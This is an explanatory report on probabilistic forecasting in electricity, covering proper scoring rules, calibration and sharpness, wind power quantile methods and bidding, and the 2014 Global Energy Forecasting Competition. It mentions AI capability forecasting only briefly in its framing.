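# Probabilistic forecasting in the energy industry and its lessons for forecasting AI capabilities

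## What a probabilistic forecast is and how it is scored

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the values a future quantity may take, instead of naming a single value. Meteorologists developed much of the method, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists renewable energy, flood risk, epidemiology and financial risk among the fields that now use it routinely. The electricity industry mainly forecasts customers' demand and the output of wind farms and solar plants. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) might predict the score that the best model will reach on a test by the end of next year, or the date when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work. Developers and outside testers also write evaluation reports, such as system cards, which are closely related to forecasts but state what an AI model can do already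 and how risky it is. Energy forecasting has fairly settled methods for expressing uncertainty and for checking afterwards whether a forecast was any good. Whether forecasts and reports about AI should meet the same standards is an open question.

The operator of a transmission grid has to keep supply equal to demand at all times, and it relies on forecasts to schedule power stations and manage reserves, according to *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026), a study of French national demand. Electricity suppliers mostly want a forecast for the next day, because they trade on the day-ahead market, while the operator also needs forecasts for the next few minutes and hours. The operator needs more than a single figure to decide how much reserve to hold, because that depends on how far demand could exceed the figure and how probable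 this is. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) includes balancing supply and demand among its examples of decisions for which one predicted value is not enough. Yet research and industry practice in load forecasting ("load" means demand) concentrated on single values for more than a hundred years, according to *Probabilistic electric load forecasting* (Hong and Fan, 2016). The paper says probabilistic forecasts became more important in the decade before it was written, and attributes this to market competition, ageing infrastructure and renewable energy.

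### Points, intervals, quantiles and densities

Suppose a utility wants to predict demand at six o'clock tomorrow evening. A point forecast is a single value with no statement of uncertainty, such as 1,000 megawatts (MW). An interval forecast is a range with a probability attached, such as 900 to 1,150 MW with probability 80%. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. If the utility thinks demand has a 90% chance of being below 1,150 MW, then 1,150 MW is its 90% quantile. The usual 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. A density forecast is a full probability distribution over the possible values, often written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. A long list of quantiles approximates a density forecast. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of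 2014 asked entrants for 99 quantiles, one for each percentage point from 1% to 99%.

*Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a predictive probability distribution over future quantities or events. This definition excludes sets of scenarios without probabilities, which planners often produce. For example, a utility may publish three curves for demand in 2035, assuming slow, medium and fast adoption of electric cars. The curves are useful for testing whether an investment plan would work in each case. But if demand later lands on the highest curve, nobody can say whether the utility forecast well or badly, because it never stated how likely that curve was. A range labelled only "low" and "high" has the same problem. If the utility assigns a probability to each scenario, the set becomes a probabilistic forecast and can be judged against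 the outcome.

Weather services also start from scenarios, but they treat them as a sample from a probability distribution. They run a numerical model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in eight runs out of ten, they forecast roughly an 80% chance of rain.

A confidence interval, unlike a forecast, expresses uncertainty about the current value of a quantity, such as an AI system's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%). A forecast of next year's time horizon has to cover both measurement uncertainty and uncertainty about a year of progress, so its range will normally be much wider.

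### Pinball loss

Forecasters judge a point forecast by subtracting it from the outcome. A probabilistic forecast is harder to judge because it is a distribution, while the outcome is one number. Forecasters score it with a scoring rule, a function that assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and then average the scores over many occasions. Lower scores are better in this report, though some authors reverse the sign.

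The score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile), a forecast q and an outcome y, it is

L(q, y) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, each megawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast costs 0.9 and each megawatt by which it falls short costs 0.1. Underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, which makes it worthwhile to quote a high value, but not an arbitrarily high one. The best value turns out to be exactly the 90% quantile. To see this, let F be the distribution that the forecaster believes in. The expected loss from quoting q is

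τ ∫ (y − q) dF(y) over y > q, plus (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) dF(y) over y < q.

Its derivative with respect to q is −τ (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ. A forecaster who reports any other value, whether out of caution or bravado, has a higher expected loss under their own beliefs.

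A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if that is the only way to get it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, in 1950. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) developed the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and the journal version, Gneiting and Raftery (2007), became a common reference. They proved that quantile scores remain proper when an increasing function first transforms both the forecast and the outcome. A utility could therefore convert megawatts into money before scoring and still have a proper score, as long as more megawatts always mean more money.

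To illustrate the pinball loss, we can compare two forecasts of the same evening's demand. Forecast A's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 900, 1,000 and 1,150 MW, and Forecast B's are 980, 1,000 and 1,020 MW.

| Forecast and actual demand | Loss at 10% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 90% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demand 1,100 MW | 20 | 50 | 5 | 25.0 |
| B, demand 1,100 MW | 12 | 50 | 72 | 44.7 |
| A, demand 1,000 MW | 10 | 0 | 15 | 8.3 |
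| B, demand 1,000 MW | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |

Both forecasts have the same median, so a comparison of point forecasts would rate them equal. (At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.) They differ in their outer quantiles. When demand is 1,100 MW, forecast B has a loss of 72 at the 90% level because it put a 90% chance on demand below 1,020 MW. When demand is 1,000 MW, B has the lower loss because it is narrower. If these were the only two possible outcomes, B would have the lower average loss only if demand was 1,000 MW on more than about 74% of such evenings. A narrow forecast scores better on average if its narrowness is justified, but it takes a run of evenings to judge that.

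The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of an interval, multiplied by 2/α, where 1 − α is the interval's nominal coverage. It equals the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. For the 80% intervals above, α is 0.2, so the multiplier is 10. If demand is 1,100 MW, A scores 250, which is its width, and B, which misses by 80 MW, scores 40 + 10 × 80 = 840.

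### Scores for whole distributions and for yes-or-no events

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the same idea to a full distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. As x increases, it steps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, which is the curve a forecaster with perfect foresight would have drawn. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast curve and this step. It is in the units of the outcome, here megawatts, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so point and probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, as *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) states for financial portfolios. The average pinball loss over a finite list of quantiles therefore approximates the CRPS up to a constant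 factor.

For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the Brier score of a predicted probability p is

Brier(p, y) = (p − y)²

and its average over many events is the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes. It is proper for a reason as short as the one for pinball loss. If the forecaster believes the probability is r, the expected score is r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p², whose derivative is 2(p − r), so the minimum is at p = r. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some authors sum the squared differences over both possible answers, which doubles every figure, so Brier scores from different sources need a check before anyone compares them. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at or below x", integrated over all thresholds x.

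The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that the forecast p gave to what actually happened:

Log score(p, y) = −log p(y)

All of these are proper, and each is used in practice. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open scores participants with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score; both are well-known forecasting platforms.

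The scores differ in how heavily they penalise a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a forecast is a normal distribution centred on 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 20 MW. The CRPS is 89 MW if demand turns out to be 1,100 MW and 189 MW if it is 1,200 MW, so the score rises by as much as the error. The log score (in natural logarithms) rises from 16.4 to 53.9, because the density of a normal distribution falls very quickly in the tails. A more cautious forecast with a standard deviation of 100 MW has log scores of 6.0 and 7.5 for the same two outcomes. The contrast is greater for yes-or-no events. A forecaster who gave 1% to something that then happened has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. If the forecaster had given it 0%, the Brier score would be 1, its maximum, but the log score would be infinite, and the forecaster's average log score would stay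 infinite however good later forecasts were.

The two scores also differ in how they treat distance. The log score depends only on the forecast's probability density at the outcome, so probability placed just beside the outcome gets no credit. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) calls the CRPS a global score because it depends on how far the entire distribution lies from the outcome.

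Gneiting and Raftery showed how much the choice of scoring rule can matter, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as the spread between them. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors and found that 1.62 gave the best average CRPS, while 2.41 gave the best average log score. The log score's factor was larger because the five runs had almost coincided on some days, and the penalty for those days was so heavy that widening the spread on every day improved the average. Gneiting and Raftery found the CRPS less sensitive to such extreme cases and considered it an attractive alternative, but they were judging weather data. Someone who cares most about never calling a possible disaster impossible might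 prefer the log score because it is so severe.

The same experiment included two scores that look reasonable but are not proper. One was the density at the outcome, without the logarithm. The other, which meteorologists had used in practice, was the probability that the forecast gave to a band within one millibar of the outcome. The factors that gave the best scores were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. A forecaster rewarded by either score would have shrunk the stated uncertainty almost to nothing, even though the data clearly called for increasing it.

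Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. In the French demand study, for example, De Vilmarest and colleagues found that letting the width of the forecast vary with the weather and the calendar improved the average CRPS only from 285 to 281 MW, but cut the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile. The CRPS gives little weight to extreme quantiles, which are the ones that matter for rare shortages. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of British prices, therefore reports the pinball loss at each quantile as well as the CRPS.

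### Calibration and sharpness

A score shows which forecaster did better but not why, so forecasters also look at calibration and sharpness separately. Calibration, which energy papers often call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, over many evenings, demand should stay below the 90% quantile about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is. It can be measured before the outcome is known, but measuring calibration requires a fair number of outcomes. Over 20 independent evenings, demand should exceed a perfectly calibrated 90% quantile twice on average, but there is a 12% chance that it never does and a 13% chance that it does so four or more times. A short record can therefore make a good forecaster's quantiles look too high or too low.

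Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Energy forecasters have since widely adopted this principle. Anyone can quote narrow intervals, so sharpness counts only if the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The width of the intervals therefore means little without their coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them.

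The standard check of calibration for a full distribution is the probability integral transform (PIT). For a forecast F and outcome y, the PIT value is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than y. If demand lands exactly on the 80% quantile, the PIT value is 0.8. When the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means that the distributions were too narrow and too many outcomes fell in the tails. A hump in the middle suggests that the distributions were too wide, and a slope to one side indicates bias.

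A flat PIT histogram does not prove that a forecaster is giving the correct distribution. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds. In each, they drew a random state with mean 0 and variance 1, then an outcome centred on that state, again with variance 1. Four forecasters predict the outcome. The ideal forecaster knows the state and gives the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores the state and gives the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. The unfocused forecaster knows the state but mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by one unit. The fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's distribution is always too high, another's is too low and the third's is too wide. All four forecasters produce PIT histograms that look flat.

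| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but they differ in the width of their prediction intervals and in their continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures calibration and sharpness together. For example, the climatological forecaster's probabilities are right in the long run but carry no information about the day in question.

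Average width and coverage can also mislead, even when used together. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose variability changes from step to step, and compared ways of drawing 95% intervals. One method covered 94.98% of outcomes with an average width of 3.79, while the correct intervals covered 95.01% with an average width of 4.00. The first method looks better on these two measures, but it keeps its average width low by shrinking the interval to a single point when the process is most variable, which is when the correct interval is widest. The interval score is proper, and it ranked the correct intervals first, at 9.55 against 10.64 (lower is better).

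### Skill against a reference forecast

A CRPS of 281 MW is neither good nor bad in itself. Demand in a small, steady system is easier to predict than demand in a large one with much electric heating, and some seasons are easier than others. Forecasters therefore compare a method with a reference forecast, a simple rule that any serious method ought to beat, such as last year's value, a trend line, or persistence (the assumption that things stay as they are). For scores whose perfect value is zero, like the CRPS, the skill score is

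Skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast) / (average score of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the simple reference rule has a skill of 0, and a forecast with negative skill did worse than that rule.

Gneiting and colleagues tested their principle on wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts from May to November 2003. Their reference method was persistence, which took the latest measured speed and added the 19 most recent errors of the same rule to form a distribution. An autoregressive model, the usual statistical method at the time, predicted from the site's own past. A third, the regime method, also used wind measurements from two towers elsewhere in the region and distinguished between weather regimes. The 90% intervals of all three covered between 88% and 91% of outcomes, but their average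 width was 7.51 metres per second for persistence, 6.55 for the autoregressive model and 5.31 for the regime method. The CRPS was 1.20 for persistence, 1.12 for the autoregressive model and 0.97 for the regime method, so the autoregressive model had a skill of 7% relative to persistence and the regime method 19%. The regime method also beat the autoregressive model in each of the seven months, which had a 1 in 128 chance of happening if the two were equally good.

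The regime method's skill drops to 13% when the reference is the autoregressive model instead of persistence. A weaker reference gives every forecaster a higher skill score. Skill scores are also an unsafe basis for paying or ranking forecasters on a handful of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are in general not proper, even when the underlying score is. The outcome affects the reference's score too, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by stating probabilities that differ from what they believe. When the underlying score is the Brier score, the advantage from such hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. With few forecasts, it is safer to compare forecasters' average proper scores on exactly the same set of questions.

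## Wind power and the first quantile forecasts

The Stateline forecasts were for wind speed, but traders and grid operators need to know how much electricity the wind will produce. Converting speed to power changes both the size and the shape of the uncertainty. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, illustrates this with the Klim wind farm in Denmark, which has 35 turbines of 600 kW each and a total capacity of 21 MW.

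### Why a single value served wind badly

A turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. The Klim turbines produce nothing below 4 metres per second (m/s). Their output then climbs steeply to its maximum at 16 m/s and stays almost flat until 25 m/s, where the turbines stop for safety. Suppose, as a simplification, that the climb is a straight line. An error of 2 m/s in the wind forecast then has very different consequences at different speeds:

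| Forecast wind | Output if the forecast is right | Output if the wind is 2 m/s weaker | Output if the wind is 2 m/s stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0 MW | 0 MW | 3.5 MW |
| 10 m/s | 10.5 MW | 7 MW | 14 MW |
| 16 m/s | 21 MW | 17.5 MW | 21 MW |
| 20 m/s | 21 MW | 21 MW | 21 MW |
| 24 m/s | 21 MW | 21 MW | 0 MW |

At 10 m/s, output can be higher or lower than forecast. At 4 m/s it can only be higher, and at 16 m/s only lower. No fixed margin, such as "plus or minus 3 MW", is right for all five rows, and a bell curve around the forecast would often assign probability to output below zero or above capacity.

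A perfect wind forecast would not remove the uncertainty either. Pinson reports that in hourly measurements from the first half of 2002, Klim produced from 0 to 7 MW when the measured wind was 5 m/s, and from 6 to 15 MW when it was 10 m/s. Wind direction and air density also affect output, and turbines shelter one another when the wind comes from certain directions.

Lopsided distributions also make it unclear what a point forecast should be. If winds of 2, 4 and 6 m/s are equally likely, the simplified farm produces 0, 0 or 3.5 MW. The median is 0 and the mean is about 1.2 MW, a value that never occurs. Most wind forecasting systems of the early 2000s forecast the mean, because their developers fitted them by minimising squared errors. *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Møller and colleagues, 2007) points out that a narrow interval around the median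 may not contain such a point forecast.

### Quantile regression on weather forecasts

*Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression* (Bremnes, 2004) estimated the quantiles directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution. Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile by minimising the sum of pinball losses at that level, whereas ordinary regression estimates the mean by minimising the sum of squared errors.

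Suppose the weather service predicts a westerly wind of 9 m/s for noon tomorrow. In the local version, the forecaster takes past weather forecasts and measured output, and gives most weight to the occasions when the predicted weather was similar. Fitting a line to these weighted cases with the pinball loss at 90% gives the 90% quantile for tomorrow, and the forecaster repeats the fit for each of the other levels. When the predicted wind is weak, the lower quantiles will bunch up near zero while the upper ones spread out, because past output did so.

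Bremnes tested the method on a Norwegian wind farm, using forecasts from the HIRLAM weather model. Giebel and Denhard (2017) report in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting* that the resulting distributions were narrower than climatology, the long-run distribution of output. They take this as a sign of skill, though narrowness alone does not prove it.

The relationship between weather and a wind farm's output drifts as turbines age and their surroundings change. Møller, Nielsen and Madsen therefore developed a time-adaptive quantile regression, which updates the fit as measurements arrive. Rerunning the whole regression each time can be slow when there are many quantiles and a long record, as *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) explains. That paper uses the adaptive method to correct existing probabilistic forecasts, and *Probabilistic wind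 power forecasting resilient to missing values* (2023) extends the approach to wind farms with gaps in their data.

### Ensembles of weather runs

The other early approach started from the ensembles that weather services already produced. *Ensemble-based Probabilistic Forecasting at Horns Rev* (Pinson and Madsen, 2009) applied it to a 160 MW wind farm off the west coast of Denmark, using data from February 2005 to January 2006. The ensemble contained 75 weather forecasts for each hour up to 48 hours ahead, from versions of a weather model that represented the physics differently.

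Pinson and Madsen first estimated the farm's own power curve from past wind forecasts and measured output, separately for each number of hours ahead. They then put each of the 75 wind speeds through the curve to get 75 values for output. To fit the curve, they minimised the perpendicular distance from each observation to it, which allows for errors in both the wind forecasts and the measured output. Ordinary least squares ignores the errors in the wind forecasts, so it would have made the curve too flat and the 75 output values too close together.

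These raw values were badly overconfident. The share of outcomes below a given quantile differed from that quantile's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, and too many outcomes fell in the tails. Pinson and Madsen cite similar results from the European and American weather services' ensembles, so the problem was not limited to their weather model.

To correct it, they replaced each of the 75 values with a small bell curve centred on it, and averaged the curves into a single density forecast. The width of each curve depended on the predicted output p, as a fraction of capacity:

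standard deviation = a + b p (1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is largest at half capacity and falls to zero at zero and full output, which mimics the effect of the power curve. With the starting values a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the standard deviation is 16 MW at those extremes and 44 MW at half output. The method then updated a and b with each new measurement to improve the log score, giving less weight to older data.

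The corrected forecasts were much better calibrated, though their upper quantiles were slightly too low. Pinson and Madsen compared their log score with two simple references over 5,700 forecast series. A uniform distribution between zero and full output, expressing complete ignorance, scores exactly 0. Climatology was perfectly calibrated because they built it from the same measurements, but it scored only slightly better, just below 0. The ensemble forecasts scored far better than either reference at all lead times, though their advantage shrank at longer lead times. They did not compare the ensemble forecasts with quantile regression, and they considered it an open question which approach was better.

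### Reliability first, then sharpness

By the mid-2000s there were several competing methods but no agreed way to compare them. Pinson and colleagues proposed a way to do so in a 2007 technical report, also published as a journal article, *Nonparametric probabilistic forecasts of wind power* (2007). They made reliability (calibration) the primary requirement and treated sharpness as part of a method's inherent value, along with resolution, the ability to give different distributions in different conditions. They chose this order because a forecaster can recalibrate unreliable quantiles afterwards, but in their view no such processing can add the information that makes a forecast sharp.

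They recommended checking each quantile separately. An 80% interval can contain 80% of outcomes even if both of its ends are too low, because the extra misses above it are offset by fewer misses below. They also warned against standard significance tests of coverage. If a forecast is wrong about a passing storm, it will probably be wrong for several hours in a row, so the misses cluster and 1,000 hours of forecasts contain much less information than 1,000 independent trials.

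Pinson and colleagues tried out the framework at Klim, using data from March 2001 to April 2003. They added 18 quantiles to an existing system's point forecasts for 1 to 43 hours ahead, using either adaptive quantile regression or adapted resampling, which built distributions from the point forecast's past errors. The evaluation covered 14,685 forecast series.

The stated probabilities were off by an average of only 0.08 percentage points for quantile regression and 0.22 for resampling, across all quantiles and lead times. One hour ahead, the 90% intervals of both methods averaged 19% of capacity in width, and they widened at longer lead times. The total pinball loss over the 18 quantiles was 0.64 of capacity for quantile regression and 0.65 for resampling, or about 0.75 and 0.76 MW per quantile, so the two methods were almost equally good.

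The averages hid large errors at low predicted output. Pinson and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups by predicted output. In the group with predictions between 1.5% and 4.5% of capacity, the stated probabilities were off by up to 16 percentage points for resampling and 10 for quantile regression. The errors were less serious in megawatts, because the low quantiles all lie very close to zero in calm weather. But a user who had seen only the overall figures would have trusted the probabilities too much on calm days.

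The conflict between measures that Gneiting and Raftery had simulated also appeared in real data. For intervals with 50% coverage, resampling looked more reliable and sharper than quantile regression, but quantile regression scored better.

### Why a trader should bid a quantile

The demand for quantiles also had an economic reason. Suppose a wind producer must commit the day before to delivering q megawatt-hours (MWh) in a certain hour, at a price of P euros per MWh, and then actually produces y. If it produces too much, it sells the surplus for 5 euros per MWh less than P. If it produces too little, it buys the shortfall for 15 euros more than P. Its revenue is

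P q + (P − 5)(y − q) = P y − 5 (y − q) if y ≥ q

P q − (P + 15)(q − y) = P y − 15 (q − y) if y < q

The term P y is what the producer would earn with perfect foresight, and the bid does not affect it. The rest is the cost of the forecast error: 5 euros for each MWh of surplus and 15 for each MWh of shortfall. This is exactly 20 times the pinball loss at level 5/20 = 0.25. The expected pinball loss is lowest at the corresponding quantile, so the producer should bid the 25% quantile. In general, the best level is

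τ = cost of surplus / (cost of surplus + cost of shortfall)

For example, if output is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 12 MWh, the mean and the median are both 8 and the 25% quantile is 6. Bidding 8 has an expected cost of 20 euros, while bidding 6 has an expected cost of 15. Bidding 4 eliminates the risk of a shortfall, but it is too cautious and has the same expected cost as bidding the median.

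A producer facing the opposite penalties should bid the 75% quantile from the same distribution. Both producers can read their bids off one density forecast, but not off a single point forecast, however accurate it is.

The rule assumes that the producer wants to maximise expected revenue, knows the penalties and is too small to influence prices. Bremnes applied it to the Nordic electricity market, also assuming that prices do not depend on how much wind power is on the market. That assumption is less plausible where wind supplies a large share of electricity, because many farms will have a surplus at the same time. Pinson and colleagues, citing a trading study by Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis, note that for traders who also want to limit their risk, the best quantile is harder to determine and may change over time.

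Tests with market data suggest that quantile bids raise revenue, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Giebel and Denhard report that in Bremnes's Norwegian case, income rose from about 75–79% of what perfect forecasts would have earned to about 79–86%, depending on the forecast horizon. But the comparison forecast used raw HIRLAM output, without the usual statistical correction for local conditions, so some of the gain may have come from correcting the weather forecast rather than from choosing a better quantile.

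*Optimisation of the bidding strategy for wind power trading* (Hamilton, McMillan and Catterson, 2015) made a cleaner comparison between quantile bids and bids at the median. Its method first predicted whether the market would have too much or too little electricity, then chose the quantile based on that prediction. In a simulation with one 2.5 MW turbine, the method saved just over £1,000 in three months, or roughly 46 pence an hour. This is modest for one turbine, but it would add up over a large portfolio if the saving grew in proportion.

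### Forecasts for several sites and hours together

In *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting* (2022), Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues still describe point forecasts, which give a single value for each future hour, as the standard for basic operation, but write that many forecasters are "beginning to see the benefit" of probabilistic ones. Forecasting systems typically combine weather forecasts with recent measurements from the site and keep adjusting their parameters. In one study they cite, using several weather providers instead of one improved accuracy by about 10%. Solar forecasting is similar to wind forecasting because solar output also lies between zero and installed capacity, and its uncertainty also depends on the level of output.

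Separate quantiles for each hour are enough for a trader who bids for each hour independently. Someone deciding whether to start a power station or how much energy to keep in storage also needs to know how the hours are related. Suppose each of six consecutive hours has a 10% chance of almost no wind. The chance that all six are calm is one in a million if the hours are independent, but 10% if calm hours always occur together. The second case requires more storage, even though the hourly quantiles are the same. The same problem arises with several wind farms that may be calm at the same time.

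In 2009, Pinson and co-workers introduced a method for turning separate hourly forecasts into possible courses of output over a whole period, and other researchers later extended it from several hours to several sites. The forecaster starts with the PIT values of past forecasts, which show where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. The forecaster converts these values to a normal distribution and estimates how strongly they are correlated from one hour to the next, then draws many random sets of values with the same correlations and converts each set back into megawatts using the latest hourly distributions. Each set is one possible course of output, and together the sets reproduce the original hourly quantiles.

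Sørensen and colleagues favour another tool, stochastic differential equations, which describe how output moves from moment to moment under random disturbances. In their example, output Y (as a fraction of capacity) follows

dY = θ (f − Y) dt + σ Y (1 − Y) dW

Here f is an existing point forecast and dW is random noise. The first term pulls output towards the forecast at a rate θ. The second adds noise that vanishes at zero output and at full capacity, so output stays within its physical limits. Because each simulated path is continuous, one calm hour tends to be followed by another.

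At Klim, Sørensen and colleagues compared the differential equation with a simpler model that drew each hour's output independently from a bell curve around the point forecast. The simpler model had the better CRPS, 0.0706 against 0.0731, because its wider intervals covered the outcomes better. Because the CRPS evaluates each hour separately, they also used the variogram score, which compares the size of the differences between pairs of hours with the size the forecast implies. The differential equation did better on this score, at 3.00 against 3.42. The variogram score cannot detect poor calibration, so they recommend using it alongside the CRPS or the log score. The comparison used one illustrative series and does not establish which type of model is better in general.

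Forecasts for individual farms should also agree with the forecast for their region. Expected values for the farms add up to the region's expected value, but quantiles do not add up. If two independent farms each have a normal forecast with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, each has a 10% quantile of 37 MW. The 10% quantile of their combined output is 82 MW, higher than the sum of 74 MW, because both farms are unlikely to have low output at the same time. Researchers have proposed several ways of making probabilistic forecasts consistent across farms, regions and time scales, but Sørensen and colleagues found no consensus on which to use.

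## Electricity demand and the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014

While wind forecasters were comparing sets of quantiles, most demand forecasters were still trying to reduce the error of a single value. *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices* (Weron, 2015) quotes a rough estimate that a utility with a peak demand of 1 gigawatt saves $300,000 a year when the average percentage error of its short-term demand forecasts falls by 1%.

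The first Global Energy Forecasting Competition, in 2012, also asked for single values. A working group of the engineers' association IEEE organised it, with one track for demand and one for wind power, and more than 200 teams took part. Ben Taieb and Hyndman came fifth of 105 teams in the demand track. They built a separate model for each hour of the day from temperatures, the calendar and past demand, and each model produced one number per hour. Later competitions asked for more:

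| Competition | What entrants forecast | What they submitted | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Demand; wind power | Single values | Past data, withheld |
| 2014 | Demand; prices; wind power; solar power | 99 quantiles | Past data, released in stages |
| 2017 | Demand in ten zones of New England | 9 quantiles | Still in the future |
| 2024 | Combined output of wind and solar plants | 9 quantiles and a market bid | Still in the future |

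### The design of the 2014 competition

The 2014 competition attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. Its four tracks each had 15 weekly tasks, of which the first three were for practice. In the demand track, entrants began with 69 months of hourly demand and 117 months of hourly temperatures from 25 weather stations. They had to forecast demand for every hour of the following month. The organisers then released that month's data before entrants forecast the next one. In the price track, each task covered the 24 hours of the next day.

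Entrants submitted 99 quantiles of demand, from 1% to 99%, for every hour, which came to about 71,000 numbers for a 30-day month. The organisers averaged the pinball loss over all quantiles and hours.

The scored demand tasks covered the months of 2011, so the outcomes already existed. Teams allowed to submit many versions of a forecast might have found one that matched the outcomes by chance. Tao Hong, one of the organisers, therefore ranked teams by their first valid entry for each task, as he explained in *Inside Leaderboard* (2014). Teams that failed more than three times to submit a forecast that beat the reference could not appear on the final leaderboard.

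The reference forecast for demand was the previous year's value for the same hour, repeated for all 99 quantiles. The organisers calculated each entry's percentage skill relative to this reference and took a weighted average over the 12 scored tasks. The weights rose steadily, so that the last task counted 12 times as much as the first, which rewarded teams that improved their methods during the competition. An average of skill scores is not strictly proper, but each task covered hundreds of hours, so entrants probably could gain little by misreporting their beliefs.

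After the competition, the organisers published the data from all four tracks, and leading teams described their methods in a journal. R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions* explains that such competitions are held because researchers had proposed many methods, but it was hard to tell which to keep without comparing them directly.

### How three leading entries worked

*A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016) describes an entry that came fourth in the demand track. The entry started with kernel density estimation, which centres a small bell curve on each past observation and averages the curves into a density forecast. Pinson and Madsen had also averaged bell curves at Horns Rev, but had not centred them on past observations. The forecast for a Tuesday at 6 pm used past Tuesdays at 6 pm and gave more weight to those from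 a similar time of year. Each weight was λ raised to the power of the distance in calendar days, ignoring the year. With λ = 0.95, an observation from the same date in an earlier year has a weight of 1, and one from 30 days earlier or later has a weight of 0.21.

They then added three refinements. The first also gave some weight to neighbouring hours of the week. The second gave more weight to past days with temperatures close to the forecast temperature. They used it only for the first day of each month because temperature forecasts lose accuracy within a few days.

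The third refinement was a quantile regression that used no weather data. For each hour of the day and each of the 99 quantile levels, it fitted a trend and a few yearly cycles to the last 500 days. Because it fitted each level separately, the 60% quantile could come out below the 50% quantile, so Haben and Giasemidis sorted the predicted quantiles into ascending order.

In the last four tasks, they used the temperature-based method for the first day of the month. For the rest of the month, they averaged the quantiles from the kernel method and the regression, using the weights that had minimised the pinball loss in earlier tasks. They used different weights for the first, second and third weeks and for the remaining days.

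In *A multiple quantile regression approach to the wind, solar, and price tracks*, Juban, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016) used one general method for all kinds of forecast. They first passed the inputs, such as weather forecasts, through radial basis functions, each of which measures how close the inputs are to a reference point. One function might respond strongly to moderate westerly wind and another to a calm, cold morning. Quantile regression on these features can follow curved relationships, such as a turbine's power curve, even though each quantile is only a weighted sum of the features. They fitted the many quantiles efficiently with an algorithm that splits a large optimisation problem into smaller ones and solves them in turn. The method finished in the top five for wind, solar and prices, and seventh for demand.

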